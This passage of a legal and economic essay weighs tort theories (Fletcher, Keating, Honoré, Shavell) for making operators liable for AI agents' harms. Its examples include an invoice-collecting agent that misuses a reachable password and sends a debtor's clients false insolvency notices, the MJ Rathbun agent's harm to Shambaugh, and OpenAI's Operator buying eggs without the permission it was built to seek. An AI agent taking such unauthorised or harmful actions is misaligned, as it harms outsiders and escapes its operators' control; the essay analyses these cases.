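Holmes also asked where liability would stop if acting were enough. If a quiet horse took fright and ran someone over, the rider would be liable, because getting on the horse helped cause the accident. He argued on policy grounds that the state should not move a loss from one person to another without some clear benefit, because people have to act, the public generally gains when they do, and courts are expensive. He added that anyone who wants more protection can buy insurance.

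The argument about choice is strongest when the harm was bizarre. It is weaker when a firm knew about the risk but left it in place because prevention was too expensive, as the Hand formula allows. That firm had a choice, since it could have asked its bookkeeper to chase the invoices. Its decision may have been sensible, but Holmes needs a further argument for why the debtor should bear the resulting loss.

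Holmes himself accepted stricter rules for straying cattle and for reservoirs like the one in *Rylands*, and he later had wider doubts. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, describes an 1897 lecture in which Holmes said that tort law came from a time of "isolated, ungeneralized wrongs", but that courts now dealt mainly with accidents caused by railways, factories and similar businesses. Sooner or later, he said, the cost of these businesses' liability became part of the price the public paid. An operator with ten thousand agents is more like one of these businesses than like the rider.

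### Risks that run one way

The legal scholar George Fletcher defended liability without fault by comparing the risks that people impose on each other. The argument in Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk.
2. People who impose a risk on others that is greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they face in return take away some of that security.
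3. Compensation is a substitute for the security the victim has lost.
4. The victim of such a "nonreciprocal" risk is therefore entitled to compensation, even if it was reasonable to take the risk.

A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the pilot. If the plane crashes into a house, the owner should receive compensation whether or not the pilot was negligent. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, a pilot seeking compensation must prove that the other was negligent.

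The invoice debtor resembles the homeowner. Its unpaid bill exposed the firm to a loss, but that is an ordinary business risk, and the firm could sue for the money. The debtor did nothing that might have led the firm's own clients to receive a false insolvency notice.

The first step is the hardest to apply here, because Fletcher was writing mainly about physical danger. Businesses take customers from each other without owing compensation, so nobody has a general right to equal security from financial loss. The debtor needs a narrower right, such as the right not to lose business because of false statements, which defamation law already protects.

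Fletcher's theory also excuses some defendants. He asks separately whether the victim deserves compensation and whether this defendant should pay it, and a defendant who could not have known of the risk may be excused from paying. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation*, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The Utah Supreme Court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have been expected to anticipate the minks' reaction.

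The careful firm would like the same excuse, but Fletcher points out that people who blast rock or dust crops usually know the typical risks of their work, so they can rarely plead ignorance. An operator might likewise have an excuse if its agent did something as strange as what the mink did, but improper pressure on a debtor is foreseeable.

### What if everyone runs agents?

Fletcher thought it would "make little sense" to apply strict liability to risks that people impose on each other equally. Suppose the debtor also runs an invoice agent, and each agent has a 2% chance a year of costing the other business $60,000. Each business would lose an average of $1,200 a year, and under strict liability each would pay the other that amount on average and both would have to pay lawyers. Fletcher says *Rylands* would have been decided differently in textile country, where mills and reservoirs were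 everywhere. If agents became that common, a victim would have to show that the operator had created more than the normal risk, which in practice means proving negligence.

Two businesses that both run agents can impose unequal risks on each other. If a bank runs 10,000 agents that can write to outsiders and a shop runs one that only sorts photos, the bank imposes far more risk on the shop than the shop does on the bank. Many victims will not run an agent at all.

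Driving law gives a reason to doubt that courts would protect these victims. Fletcher treats driving as a reciprocal risk among people who drive normally. Pedestrians do not endanger drivers in the same way, so his theory suggests they should receive compensation without proving fault. American courts generally make them prove negligence anyway. Fletcher's argument could remain sound for many victims of agents, but courts might still reject it once using agents is as ordinary as driving.

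### Taking the bad luck with the good

Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave a different reason in a 1988 article. He compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their actions turn out well, even if they were lucky, so they cannot fairly disown the results when they are unlucky. Honoré's *Responsibility and Fault* (2002) calls this "outcome responsibility" and holds that people incur it just by intervening in the world. If the invoice agent had found a clever, lawful way to collect the debt, the firm would have kept the money, even though nobody there had thought of it.

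But this theory makes almost everyone responsible. A *Book Review* in the *Columbia Journal of European Law* notes that under the theory people always intervene, by acting or failing to act, and so always bear responsibility. The debtor left its bill unpaid and protected its portal with only a password, so it intervened too. Honoré did not think outcome responsibility was enough for legal liability. He wanted a further reason, such as the special risk an activity carries, which leads back to a comparison of risks much like Fletcher's.

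Honoré also thought that holding people to their bets was fair only if they gained from the arrangement over time. Operators will gain if their agents succeed more often than they fail. But they also need to know what they are risking. *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin, 2018) considers whether people who blamelessly contributed to climate change should have to put it right. Zellentin notes that arguments for making blameless people liable usually appeal to social practices, such as strict liability. Operators of agents have no settled practice of this kind, so a legislature that wants strict liability should announce it before it applies.

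### Who benefits from the agent?

Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that fairness depends on who benefits from a risk. When people take risks, they gain freedom to pursue their own aims, but other people lose some security. If everyone gains and loses equally, nobody has much to complain about. But if one side gets most of the benefit, fairness requires it to bear a matching share of the burden, including the cost of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The invoice firm gets its bills paid and the debtor gets nothing from the agent, so the firm should pay for the harm.

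However, Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, limits this argument to the "world of activities", where an enterprise repeats a risk so often that it can predict its accidents and spread their cost. A company that fills enough bottles, for example, knows that some will burst. In the "world of acts", individuals and small firms take occasional risks, and an accident is a disaster for whoever has to pay. Keating prefers negligence here because strict liability is no fairer and costs more to run.

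This distinction also matters when everyone runs agents. Fletcher objects to strict liability for equal risks because he assumes that it only moves a large loss from one unlucky party to another. Keating agrees with him about the world of acts. But if operators can spread the loss among everyone who benefits from agents, strict liability may be fairer even when the risks are mutual.

A five-person firm with one agent seems to belong to the world of acts, although Keating excludes small firms that are part of a larger organised business, such as hauliers that carry petrol for refineries. Suppose a developer rents the same agent to 10,000 firms, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a $60,000 loss. About 200 outsiders a year would lose a total of $12 million, which a charge of $1,200 per firm would cover. This is a good argument for making the whole group pay, through the developer's price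 or insurance, but a weaker one for making one unlucky firm pay alone.

Keating's argument fits OpenAI better than it fits MJ Rathbun's operator. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents for its own purposes, while the operator apparently made no money from the project and had nobody to share the cost with. Fletcher's argument is more useful to Shambaugh, who had done nothing to put the operator's reputation at risk.

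### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

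Machines that learn do not fit either case. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings and had to make some mistakes to learn. Matthias argues that if nobody had enough control, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

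*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and points out that no user, developer or deployer fully controls them. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report that some scholars think the gap already exists.

People with incomplete control still have some control, though, so somebody may well be to blame in the original version of the invoice case, where the firm left a password within reach. The gap exists only when everyone involved has taken reasonable care.

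Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but his argument is much less convincing about liability. He admits that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but objects that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that does not guarantee that a particular lift will. This is a fair point about blame, which depends on what somebody could have known and done in that case. But an operator that expects ten harms in a million tasks can set aside money for ten victims without knowing which tasks will go wrong.

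Even if nobody is to blame, somebody bears the loss. Matthias says society sometimes shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, but the invoice debtor has no public fund to claim from. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) similarly argues that when people assign a share of fault to an AI system, somebody else will probably pay for that share, and it may be the victim, who would receive less compensation.

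### Judging a person and allocating a loss

If a court finds nobody to blame, it can punish nobody, and no innocent person has to be punished instead. Compensation is different because the $60,000 is already lost. If the careful firm does not pay, the debtor bears the loss, although it did nothing wrong either. The firm's innocence is enough reason not to punish it, but is not enough to determine which of two innocent parties should bear the loss. To choose between them, a court needs some other difference, such as who launched the agent, who benefited from it or who imposed the risk.

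Holmes gave a fair account of this argument, which is that the loss should fall on the person who chose to act, not on someone who had no part in causing the harm. He replied that strict liability still, in effect, punishes people for bad luck and offends the sense of justice. The philosopher Thomas Nagel likewise called it "irrational" as a moral position.

Keating answers that liability for negligence depends on luck too. He borrows an example from Jeremy Waldron about two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely, while Fate hits a motorcyclist and owes $5 million, which bankrupts him. The same could happen to fifty firms that carelessly leave passwords within reach of their agents. If only one agent misuses a password, its firm owes $60,000 and the other forty-nine owe nothing. Anyone who rejects strict liability because it depends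 on luck should find negligence liability troubling too.

People can also owe compensation for harm they cause by acting reasonably. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock during a storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that he had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owner pay. These conclusions are consistent on Keating's account of strict liability, in which the wrong is only a failure to repair the harm, whereas in negligence it is the defendant's conduct.

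*Vincent* shows that a duty to compensate can exist without blame, so an operator needs a better defence than "I did nothing wrong". But it does not prove that the careful firm should pay, because the captain knowingly used the dock to save his ship, while the firm never chose to sacrifice the debtor's business.

The same idea is familiar outside the law. A guest who trips and breaks a vase will usually offer to replace it, even if everyone agrees it was an accident. In *Strict Liability in Private Law*, Gardner argues that people can face unwelcome moral consequences for blameless actions, such as a duty to explain themselves. In *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, Adams (2014) asks how people should behave in view of their connection to a bad outcome, which is a separate question from whether they deserve blame. But replacing a vase is easier than finding $60,000, and a small firm that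 has to close may not care whether the court calls the payment compensation or punishment.

### What does intent add?

If the firm had told its agent to ruin the debtor, the debtor would still have lost $60,000, but its owners would have good reason to resent the firm as well as to want their money back. The firm would have made their loss its goal. It could not claim ignorance or say that the risk was worth taking for efficient invoicing.

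Intent matters so much for punishment, including punitive damages, because punishment expresses a judgment about the person and can add to the suffering the harm has already caused. An intent requirement reserves the harshest judgment for people who chose the harm. Compensation covers the victim's loss, which is the same whether or not the harm was intended.

Intent still strengthens a claim for compensation, since nearly everyone agrees that a person who deliberately causes a loss should pay for it. But compensation can be justified without intent. Fletcher treats an intentional blow as a sudden, extreme increase in the risk to a particular victim, and considers the attacker's malice irrelevant to the victim's right to recover. An order to ruin the debtor would likewise raise the chance of harm from perhaps 2% to something much higher. That would strengthen the debtor's claim, but the lower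 risk might already have been enough to justify compensation.

The case for considering intent is stronger when deciding how much hardship the law may impose on the operator. A firm that set out to ruin the debtor could hardly complain if the judgment put it out of business. The careful firm could fairly ask for time to pay, or for a rule that spread the cost among all firms using the same agent.

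## Which rule gives operators the most reason to supervise?

Liability rules determine who bears a loss, but they also affect how many losses happen, because an operator that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared rules by the benefits people get from an activity, minus the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them. He set aside fairness, legal costs and people's dislike of risk. His basic model also assumes that courts judge care correctly and, implicitly, that operators can pay what they owe.

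### How much checking is worth it?

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) gives the total cost as x + p(x)h, where x is what an injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum.

Suppose an agent run (one task from start to finish) can cause a stranger $20,000 of harm. The operator can leave the agent alone, spot-check its actions or review all of them.

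| | No checks | Spot checks | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $0 | $2 | $12 |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm | $20 | $4 | $2 |
| Total cost | $20 | $6 | $14 |

Spot checks are best. Full review is safer, but it costs an extra $10 and prevents only another $2 of expected harm.

The example assumes that supervision reduces harm without eliminating it, which seems realistic. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs, although OpenAI had built it to ask permission before such purchases. People can still prevent some harm, and in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) warns that calling AI "autonomous" and "unpredictable" leads policymakers to underestimate how much.

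### What the operator would choose

An operator that cares only about money considers its own cost rather than the total cost. The next table shows what the operator expects to pay for each run, including checks and damages.

| Rule | No checks | Spot checks | Full review | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | $0 | $2 | $12 | No checks |
| Recklessness, if it does not know the risk | $0 | $2 | $12 | No checks |
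| Recklessness, if it knows the risk | $20 | $2 | $12 | Spot checks |
| Negligence | $20 | $2 | $12 | Spot checks |
| Strict liability | $20 | $6 | $14 | Spot checks |

Under an intent rule, the operator never pays for uninstructed harm, so even a $2 check is wasted money. Under negligence, a court applying the Hand formula would require spot checks but not full review. The operator therefore makes the spot checks and owes nothing if harm happens anyway. Under strict liability, it pays for the remaining harm too, but spot checks are still its cheapest option. So in this simple case, a sensible operator checks no more under strict liability than under negligence.

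A recklessness rule gives an operator a reason to supervise only if it knows the risk, and even then a court might not consider a 1 in 1,000 chance serious enough. The rule can also discourage an operator from finding out. Suppose a test that would reveal the risk costs $1 a run. Under recklessness, an operator that tests must then make spot checks too, so it pays $3, while an operator that doesn't test pays nothing. Under negligence, an operator that skips the test is still liable if a reasonable firm would have tested, so it would rather pay $3 than $20. Under strict liability, an operator that tests and checks pays $7, which is also much less than $20.

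The advice from lawyers at Ballard Spahr to document risk assessments therefore mainly suits companies that already know of a danger or expect a reassuring result.

### The run that is worth only $4

An operator may launch an agent under negligence that it would not launch under strict liability. Suppose a run is worth $4 to the operator before it pays for checks. Under negligence, the operator spends $2 on spot checks and keeps $2. But the run also causes $4 of expected harm to strangers, so its total cost is $6, which is more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay the whole $6, so it doesn't launch the agent.

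Over 100,000 such runs, an operator under the negligence rule would gain $200,000. About twenty strangers would lose a total of $400,000, and none could recover anything, because the operator had been careful every time. Under an intent rule, about a hundred victims would lose a total of $2 million.

Shavell's best-known point concerns the model's second step, choosing the activity level, which is how much of the activity to do once care is at its best level. His example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim. Under a negligence rule, the driver doesn't have to compensate a pedestrian he hits despite taking due care, so he has no reason to ask whether the trip is worth the danger. The problem is probably worse with agents, because a pointless run may cost a few cents and take nobody's time, whereas the driver at least gives up an afternoon.

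The same thing happens when a firm sells its agent's work to customers. Under negligence, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running and checking the agent. That price leaves out the $4 of expected harm, so customers buy too much. Under strict liability, the firm has to include the $4 in its price.

Courts could in principle treat an unnecessary run as careless, but they rarely do anything like this. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts do not investigate whether a defendant's mileage was socially desirable. Shavell suggests they avoid the question because they would have to decide how far each person ought to drive. An operator's logs make its runs easy to count, but a court would still need to know what each one was worth to the operator.

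A court could instead set the standard of care higher than the cheapest level, which would make every run more expensive. But if it required full review, the operator would not spend $12 to comply. It would spend $2 on spot checks and accept being found negligent, with expected damages of $4. As Shavell notes, an operator facing such a high standard is in effect strictly liable, so it would drop the run worth $4 but still launch one worth $10. A tax of $4 a run on top of ordinary negligence liability would also make the operator face the full $6. However, the government would have to estimate the expected harm, and the right tax would differ between tasks such as sorting photos and chasing debtors.

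Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts should not rule out strict liability just because an activity is common. This matters under his earlier model because low-value runs would do little damage if only three firms ran agents, but there could be millions of such runs once every firm has agents.

### A policy that nobody follows

Suppose courts can tell whether the operator had a written supervision policy but not whether anyone made the spot checks. The policy costs 50 cents a run and prevents no harm.

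Under negligence, an operator with a policy appears careful and pays no damages, so it spends 50 cents on the policy and nothing on checks. The total cost is then $20.50 a run, slightly more than if the court had ignored supervision. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm with or without a policy, so it skips the policy and makes the spot checks.

Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Courts can rarely find out, so they cannot make it part of the standard of care, but a driver who has to pay for every accident still has a reason to look. In his 1980 article, he extends the point to anything that courts leave out of the standard, including a firm's research into safer technology. For an operator, such omissions might include how long it tests an agent before using it, or whether it gives a delicate job to a person instead.

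Computers could make more of this visible. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that machines now record accidents in such detail that courts can often infer fault without finding a faulty line of code. An agent's log could show that an employee approved 300 actions in ten minutes, which is too fast for proper supervision. But if the employee took half a minute over each action, the log could not show whether they were reading. Negligence therefore works better for agents than it did in the rear-view mirror example, but strict liability still works better where supervision depends on paying attention.

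### Where negligence does better

Strict liability leads to more claims than negligence. A careful operator under negligence should rarely lose a case, so its victims have little reason to sue. Under strict liability, every harm supports a claim, and with spot checks harm occurs in one of every 5,000 runs. If each claim costs the two sides $10,000 in legal fees, that adds $2 a run. For a run worth $50, which the operator would launch and check under either rule, the extra $2 does not improve safety. Each negligence case probably costs more, since both sides need evidence about care, but there should be fewer of them. Shavell admits that his model does not explain why negligence is the dominant rule, and suggests looking at costs like these.

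Courts also make mistakes, because the precaution that would have prevented an accident tends to look obvious afterward. Suppose a second spot check costs another $1 and reduces expected harm from $4 to $3.50. It isn't worth making. But suppose the operator thinks half of juries would call one check too few. Making one check would then cost it $4, $2 for the check and $2 in expected damages, while making two would cost $3 and avoid liability, so it will make the second check. If other firms do the same, experts will eventually testify that two checks are normal, and the standard will rise. In that case negligence produces more supervision than strict liability, but the extra supervision is wasteful.

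Mark Grady, a law professor at UCLA, thinks economists exaggerate this danger because their models leave out causation (*Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, 1994). An operator that omits the second check should be liable only for accidents that the check would have prevented. Those accidents cost 50 cents a run. If half of juries find against the operator, it expects to pay 25 cents a run, so it would not spend $1 to avoid that. Grady's argument depends on juries taking causation as seriously as he does, and they may judge causation no better than they judge care.

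**Benefits to other people** can reverse the result for the $4 run. Suppose the agent fixes bugs in free software, as MJ Rathbun was supposed to do, and each run is worth $4 to its operator and $3 to users who pay nothing. The run is worth $7 in total and costs $6, so it should go ahead, but strict liability stops it because the operator counts only its own $4. Cooter and Porat (2014) similarly argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that lighter liability is desirable for medicine, which benefits others, but not for driving. The invoice agent is more like driving. A subsidy of $3 a run, of the kind Weil suggests, would also solve the problem if the government could tell which runs deserved it.

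Victims can sometimes prevent harm too. Suppose a company could spend $1 on login codes to reduce the expected harm from $4 to $1. The total cost would fall from $6 to $4. If the operator must always pay full compensation, the company has no reason to spend the $1, at least if agents are the only intruders it worries about. The standard legal remedy is the defence of contributory negligence, which in its traditional form denies compensation to a careless victim. With that defence, the company buys the codes to protect its claim.

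The defence doesn't affect how much the victim exposes itself to risk. In Shavell's example, drivers under strict liability drive the right number of miles, but pedestrians walk too many. Under negligence, pedestrians walk the right number and drivers drive too many. He proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Shavell thinks this helps to explain strict liability for wild animals, whose victims are usually just going about their lives. Having clients and a website, as the invoice debtor did, is similarly ordinary. Negligence is a better fit when the victim is a marketplace that invites strangers' agents to trade on it, because the marketplace chooses how much of that risk to take on.

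Another problem with strict liability is that it gives operators less reason to keep honest logs. Under negligence, a careful operator wants logs to prove that it was careful, but under strict liability that proof is no defense, and the logs may mainly help the victim show that the agent caused the harm. The operator still needs logs for its spot checks, but it could delete them after a week.

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He doesn't think any change in the liability rules can adequately solve this, and he wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. Operators usually know less about the model than developers do, so their silence does less damage, but they may be the only people who know what a particular agent did.

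### Approving actions all day

Negligence may be stricter in practice than in Shavell's model, because even careful people have lapses. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement* (1931), an employee had to brake each roller-coaster car before it reached a curve. He apparently failed to brake one car, and it left the track. The court held that this failure would be negligence in itself, no matter how many cars he had braked correctly.

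Grady uses the case to distinguish how often somebody should take a precaution, such as braking every car, from how often a reasonable person will manage it. The Hand formula determines only the first. Nobody is perfectly consistent, and trying to be would be too burdensome. Grady cites an estimate that drivers make an error every two miles and have a collision every 61,000 miles, or about 30,000 errors for each collision. Courts nevertheless tend to treat any lapse that causes harm as negligence, even if the person lapses no more often than is reasonable. Grady calls this a "pocket of strict liability" inside negligence law.

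De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, turn his idea into a model. In their example, a nurse has to check a machine 500 times a year. Four hours of training cost $5,000 and leave a 1% chance of forgetting any given check, while twenty hours cost $25,000 and leave none. Including the cost of the checks and the expected harm, the total is $64,500 with the short course and $75,000 with the long one. The nurse sensibly takes the short course, misses about five checks a year, and is liable whenever one of those lapses causes harm.

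An employee who approves an agent's actions all day is in much the same position. Suppose she handles 300 requests a day for 250 days a year and wrongly approves one in a thousand, which makes 75 mistakes a year, most of them harmless. If she approves a false insolvency notice, the debtor will argue that anyone who had read it would have stopped it. The firm would then be vicariously liable for her carelessness, even if it had trained her well and given her a reasonable workload.

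Lapses like this would change the result for the $4 run. Suppose spot checks leave $4 in expected harm, $3 of it from actions that a checker saw and wrongly approved. If courts penalise every lapse, an operator under negligence would expect to pay $5 a run, including $2 for the checks, and would no longer launch the agent for a run worth $4. Strict liability would cost it $6, so most of the difference between the two rules would disappear.

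More approval requests would not necessarily help. De Mot and Depoorter cite research suggesting that repeated tasks interfere with one another, so a doctor who worries about one machine is more likely to forget another. If an operator responds to a lawsuit by sending its staff twice as many requests, they may read each one less carefully.

The operator could instead use an automatic block, which doesn't depend on a person staying alert. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) calls such measures durable precautions, like a fence or a fire escape, as opposed to precautions that people must keep repeating. Replacing approvals with blocks will often make an agent safer. But Cooter and Porat warn that liability for lapses can push people towards methods with fewer lapses but more danger overall. Suppose an automatic filter costs $1 a run and leaves $6 of expected harm. The total is $7,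 which is worse than spot checks. But if courts accept the filter as reasonable, the operator will choose it because it pays $1 instead of $5.

Grady's later article also qualifies his earlier one. American juries often forgive lapses, and appeal courts let them. In *Minnegren v. Nozar* (2016), two independent witnesses said that a driver had run a stop sign before hitting the plaintiff's car. The driver told the court that he was "only human", the jury found for him, and the verdict stood. Grady calls the result a "stochastic tax" on negligent behaviour, one that people pay only some of the time. If juries forgave one lapse in three, the operator's expected bill would fall from $5 to $4, and the operator would break even on the $4 run. Negligence is therefore close to strict liability for operators that rely on human approval, though how close depends partly on how often juries forgive lapses.

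### Making the operator prove its supervision

Under the defence Cooter and Porat propose, injurers would not be liable for a lapse if they proved that they had taken reasonable steps to avoid lapsing. For a driver, such steps include sleeping properly before a long journey. For an operator, they might include employing enough reviewers, giving them breaks and limiting the number of requests. Courts can rarely observe these steps unless the injurer keeps records, and the defence would give injurers a reason to keep them.

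The defence may suit agents better than surgeons. Grady explains that courts rarely let juries hear about a surgeon's past mistakes, apparently because two forgotten sponges are weak evidence of whether the surgeon is worse than average. Measuring the surgeon's true error rate is usually too expensive. An operator's log could show all 75,000 of an employee's decisions in a year, though somebody would still have to work out which ones were wrong.

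Two broader hybrids also make the operator produce evidence. Under strict liability with a defence of proven supervision, the operator pays unless it proves that it supervised the agent properly. A German farmer whose working dog causes harm faces a similar rule. Under negligence with the burden of proof reversed, the operator pays unless it proves that it took reasonable care in general.

To compare the rules, suppose good records cost 50 cents a run and always convince the court. Without records, nobody can tell whether the operator made any checks, and under ordinary negligence only one in twenty victims of an unchecked agent can prove the lack of checks. The table shows the operator's expected cost per run, ignoring lapses for now.

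| Rule | No checks | Spot checks, no records | Spot checks and records | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $1 | $2 | $2.50 | No checks |
| Negligence, burden reversed | $20 | $6 | $2.50 | Checks and records |
| Strict liability with the defence | $20 | $6 | $2.50 | Checks and records |
| Plain strict liability | $20 | $6 | $6.50 | Checks, no records |

Ordinary negligence fails here because missing evidence helps the operator. Both hybrids correct this and are the only rules in the table that lead the operator to keep records. But they also let the $4 run go ahead, because a careful operator with records pays only $2.50.

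The two hybrids differ when an employee has a lapse. With the burden reversed, the operator's own records may show that the employee approved the harmful action, so the operator cannot prove that everyone took reasonable care. If lapses again account for $3 of the remaining harm, the operator pays $5.50 a run and gives up the $4 run. A defence of proven supervision could be more lenient if it requires only that the operator had a good system and followed it. One wrong approval would not then defeat the defence, and the operator would still pay $2.50. Legislators who want to discourage low-value runs should therefore prefer the reversed burden, while those who want to protect conscientious firms should prefer the defence.

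Both hybrids depend on what courts accept as proof. If the 50-cent written policy is enough, operators will buy it and skip the checks, as they would under ordinary negligence. One approach that Haykel describes offers immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. Such audits could provide better proof. An auditor could slip harmful requests into the queue and count how many the reviewers caught, which would measure their attention in a way that a policy or a log can't.

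A legislature could also make the defence partial. If proven supervision halved the damages, an operator with checks and records would expect to pay $4.50 a run, compared with $6 without records and $20 without checks. So it would check, keep records and give up the $4 run. But the victim of a well-supervised agent would receive only $10,000 of the $20,000 it lost. Plain strict liability with a separate legal duty to keep logs would compensate that victim in full, provided somebody enforced the duty.

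## What if the operator cannot pay or be found?

An operator will spend money to avoid damages only if it expects to pay them. MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name, so Shambaugh had nobody to sue, and a hobbyist might not have had much money anyway. Economists call people and firms judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) includes those who could pay part of the award.

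### An operator with $1,000

Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In the spot-check example, one unchecked run in 1,000 causes $20,000 of harm, and spending $2 on checks reduces the chance to one in 5,000. An operator with only $1,000 expects to lose $1 per unchecked run instead of $20, so it won't spend $2 on checks, whichever rule applies.

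| Operator's assets | No checks, either rule | Spot checks, negligence | Spot checks, strict liability | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.20 | No checks under either rule |
| $2,250 | $2.25 | $2.00 | $2.45 | Checks under negligence only |
| $3,000 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.60 | Checks under both rules |

If A is the operator's assets, an unchecked run has an expected cost to the operator of A/1,000. A checked run costs $2 under negligence and an expected $2 + A/5,000 under strict liability. Checking is therefore cheaper only if the operator has more than $2,000 in assets under negligence, or more than $2,500 under strict liability. The threshold is lower under negligence because a careful operator owes nothing, so spending $2 on checks removes its whole expected liability. Under strict liability, the operator still pays for harm that the checks fail to prevent,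 so the same $2 removes only four-fifths of that liability.

Economists disagree about whether negligence always produces more care than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care if care costs money instead of effort. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, explains that victims might have taken the money spent on care anyway, so care is effectively cheaper. He adds that the effect is small when harm is unlikely. Here it reduces the cost of a $2 check by about 0.04 cents. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute that negligence always does better.

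Strict liability also does much less to discourage low-value runs. An operator with $5,000 makes the checks but expects to pay only $3 a run, so it launches the agent for a run worth $4, although the total cost is $6. Strict liability would deter the operator from that run only if it had more than $10,000. The same assets also have to cover every run. An operator with $1,000 that launches 10,000 unchecked runs should expect about ten harms, but it can lose at most $1,000 in total, or ten cents a run.

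Very large firms can be judgment-proof too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on safety to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. The $200 million option is easily the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the two safer options. His figures seem to support this only for the $50 million option. A developer that negligently chose the $10 million option would expect to lose $60 million, which is the $10 million plus a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion in assets. It would spend $50 million to avoid that loss, but not $200 million.

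### Harm that nobody traces

Victims of an agent may never learn who launched it. The invoice debtor could guess, because the agent was trying to collect one firm's bills, but a company that finds a strange login from a rented server may not know whom to sue.

Suppose a fraction q of victims can identify the operator, win and collect. An unchecked run then costs the operator $20q. A checked run costs $2 under negligence and $2 + $4q under strict liability. Strict liability leads the operator to spot-check only if q is at least one in eight, and negligence only if q is at least one in ten. Strict liability would stop the run worth $4 only if more than half of victims collected.

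These fractions match the asset thresholds because $2,500 is an eighth of $20,000, and paying an eighth of every award costs the same on average as paying the full award an eighth of the time. The two problems differ, however, when a precaution makes harm smaller instead of rarer. An alert that limits the loss to $10,000 saves nothing for an operator with only $2,500, who loses all of it either way, but it halves the expected bill of a rich operator that only one victim in eight can find.

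In theory, courts can correct for untraced harm by increasing the damages. If the operator has a probability q of being held liable and the court awards D, the operator expects to pay q × D for each harm it causes. This equals the victim's loss, h, when D = h/q. If one victim in ten succeeds, the award for a $20,000 loss should be $200,000. A checked run then costs the operator, on average, $2 plus $200,000 × 1/10 × 1/5,000, which is the full $6.

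This remedy has obvious difficulties. An operator that has only $20,000 cannot pay an award of $200,000. The one victim who traces the operator receives ten times its loss, and the other nine receive nothing unless the extra money goes into a fund for them. The court also has to estimate q. Nobody can count the cases that victims never traced, but the court could at least consider how the operator behaved. If every message the agent sent named its operator, q is close to one and the court should add little or nothing. An operator that used throwaway accounts to hide should face a large multiplier, which would give it a reason not to hide.

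### Making operators insure

Operators with few assets will rarely buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the operator with $1,000 bought $20,000 of cover, 95% of the premium would pay for losses it could not have paid itself. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

The effect of compulsory insurance on supervision depends on whether the insurer can tell if the operator makes spot checks. If it can, a fair premium is $4 a run with checks and $20 without, so the operator will spend $2 on checks to save $16. The operator now pays the full $6 for each run, so it also gives up the run worth $4. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and a fully insured operator has no reason to check. Compulsory insurance could then make things worse, because an operator with $3,000 that used to check to protect its own money would stop.

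Insurers should be able to see much of what operators do. They could require certain approval settings and read the logs, much as some car insurers use data recorded by the car. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest tying premiums to safety standards and certification. They also expect insurance requirements to be hard to enforce against people who misuse models anyone can download.

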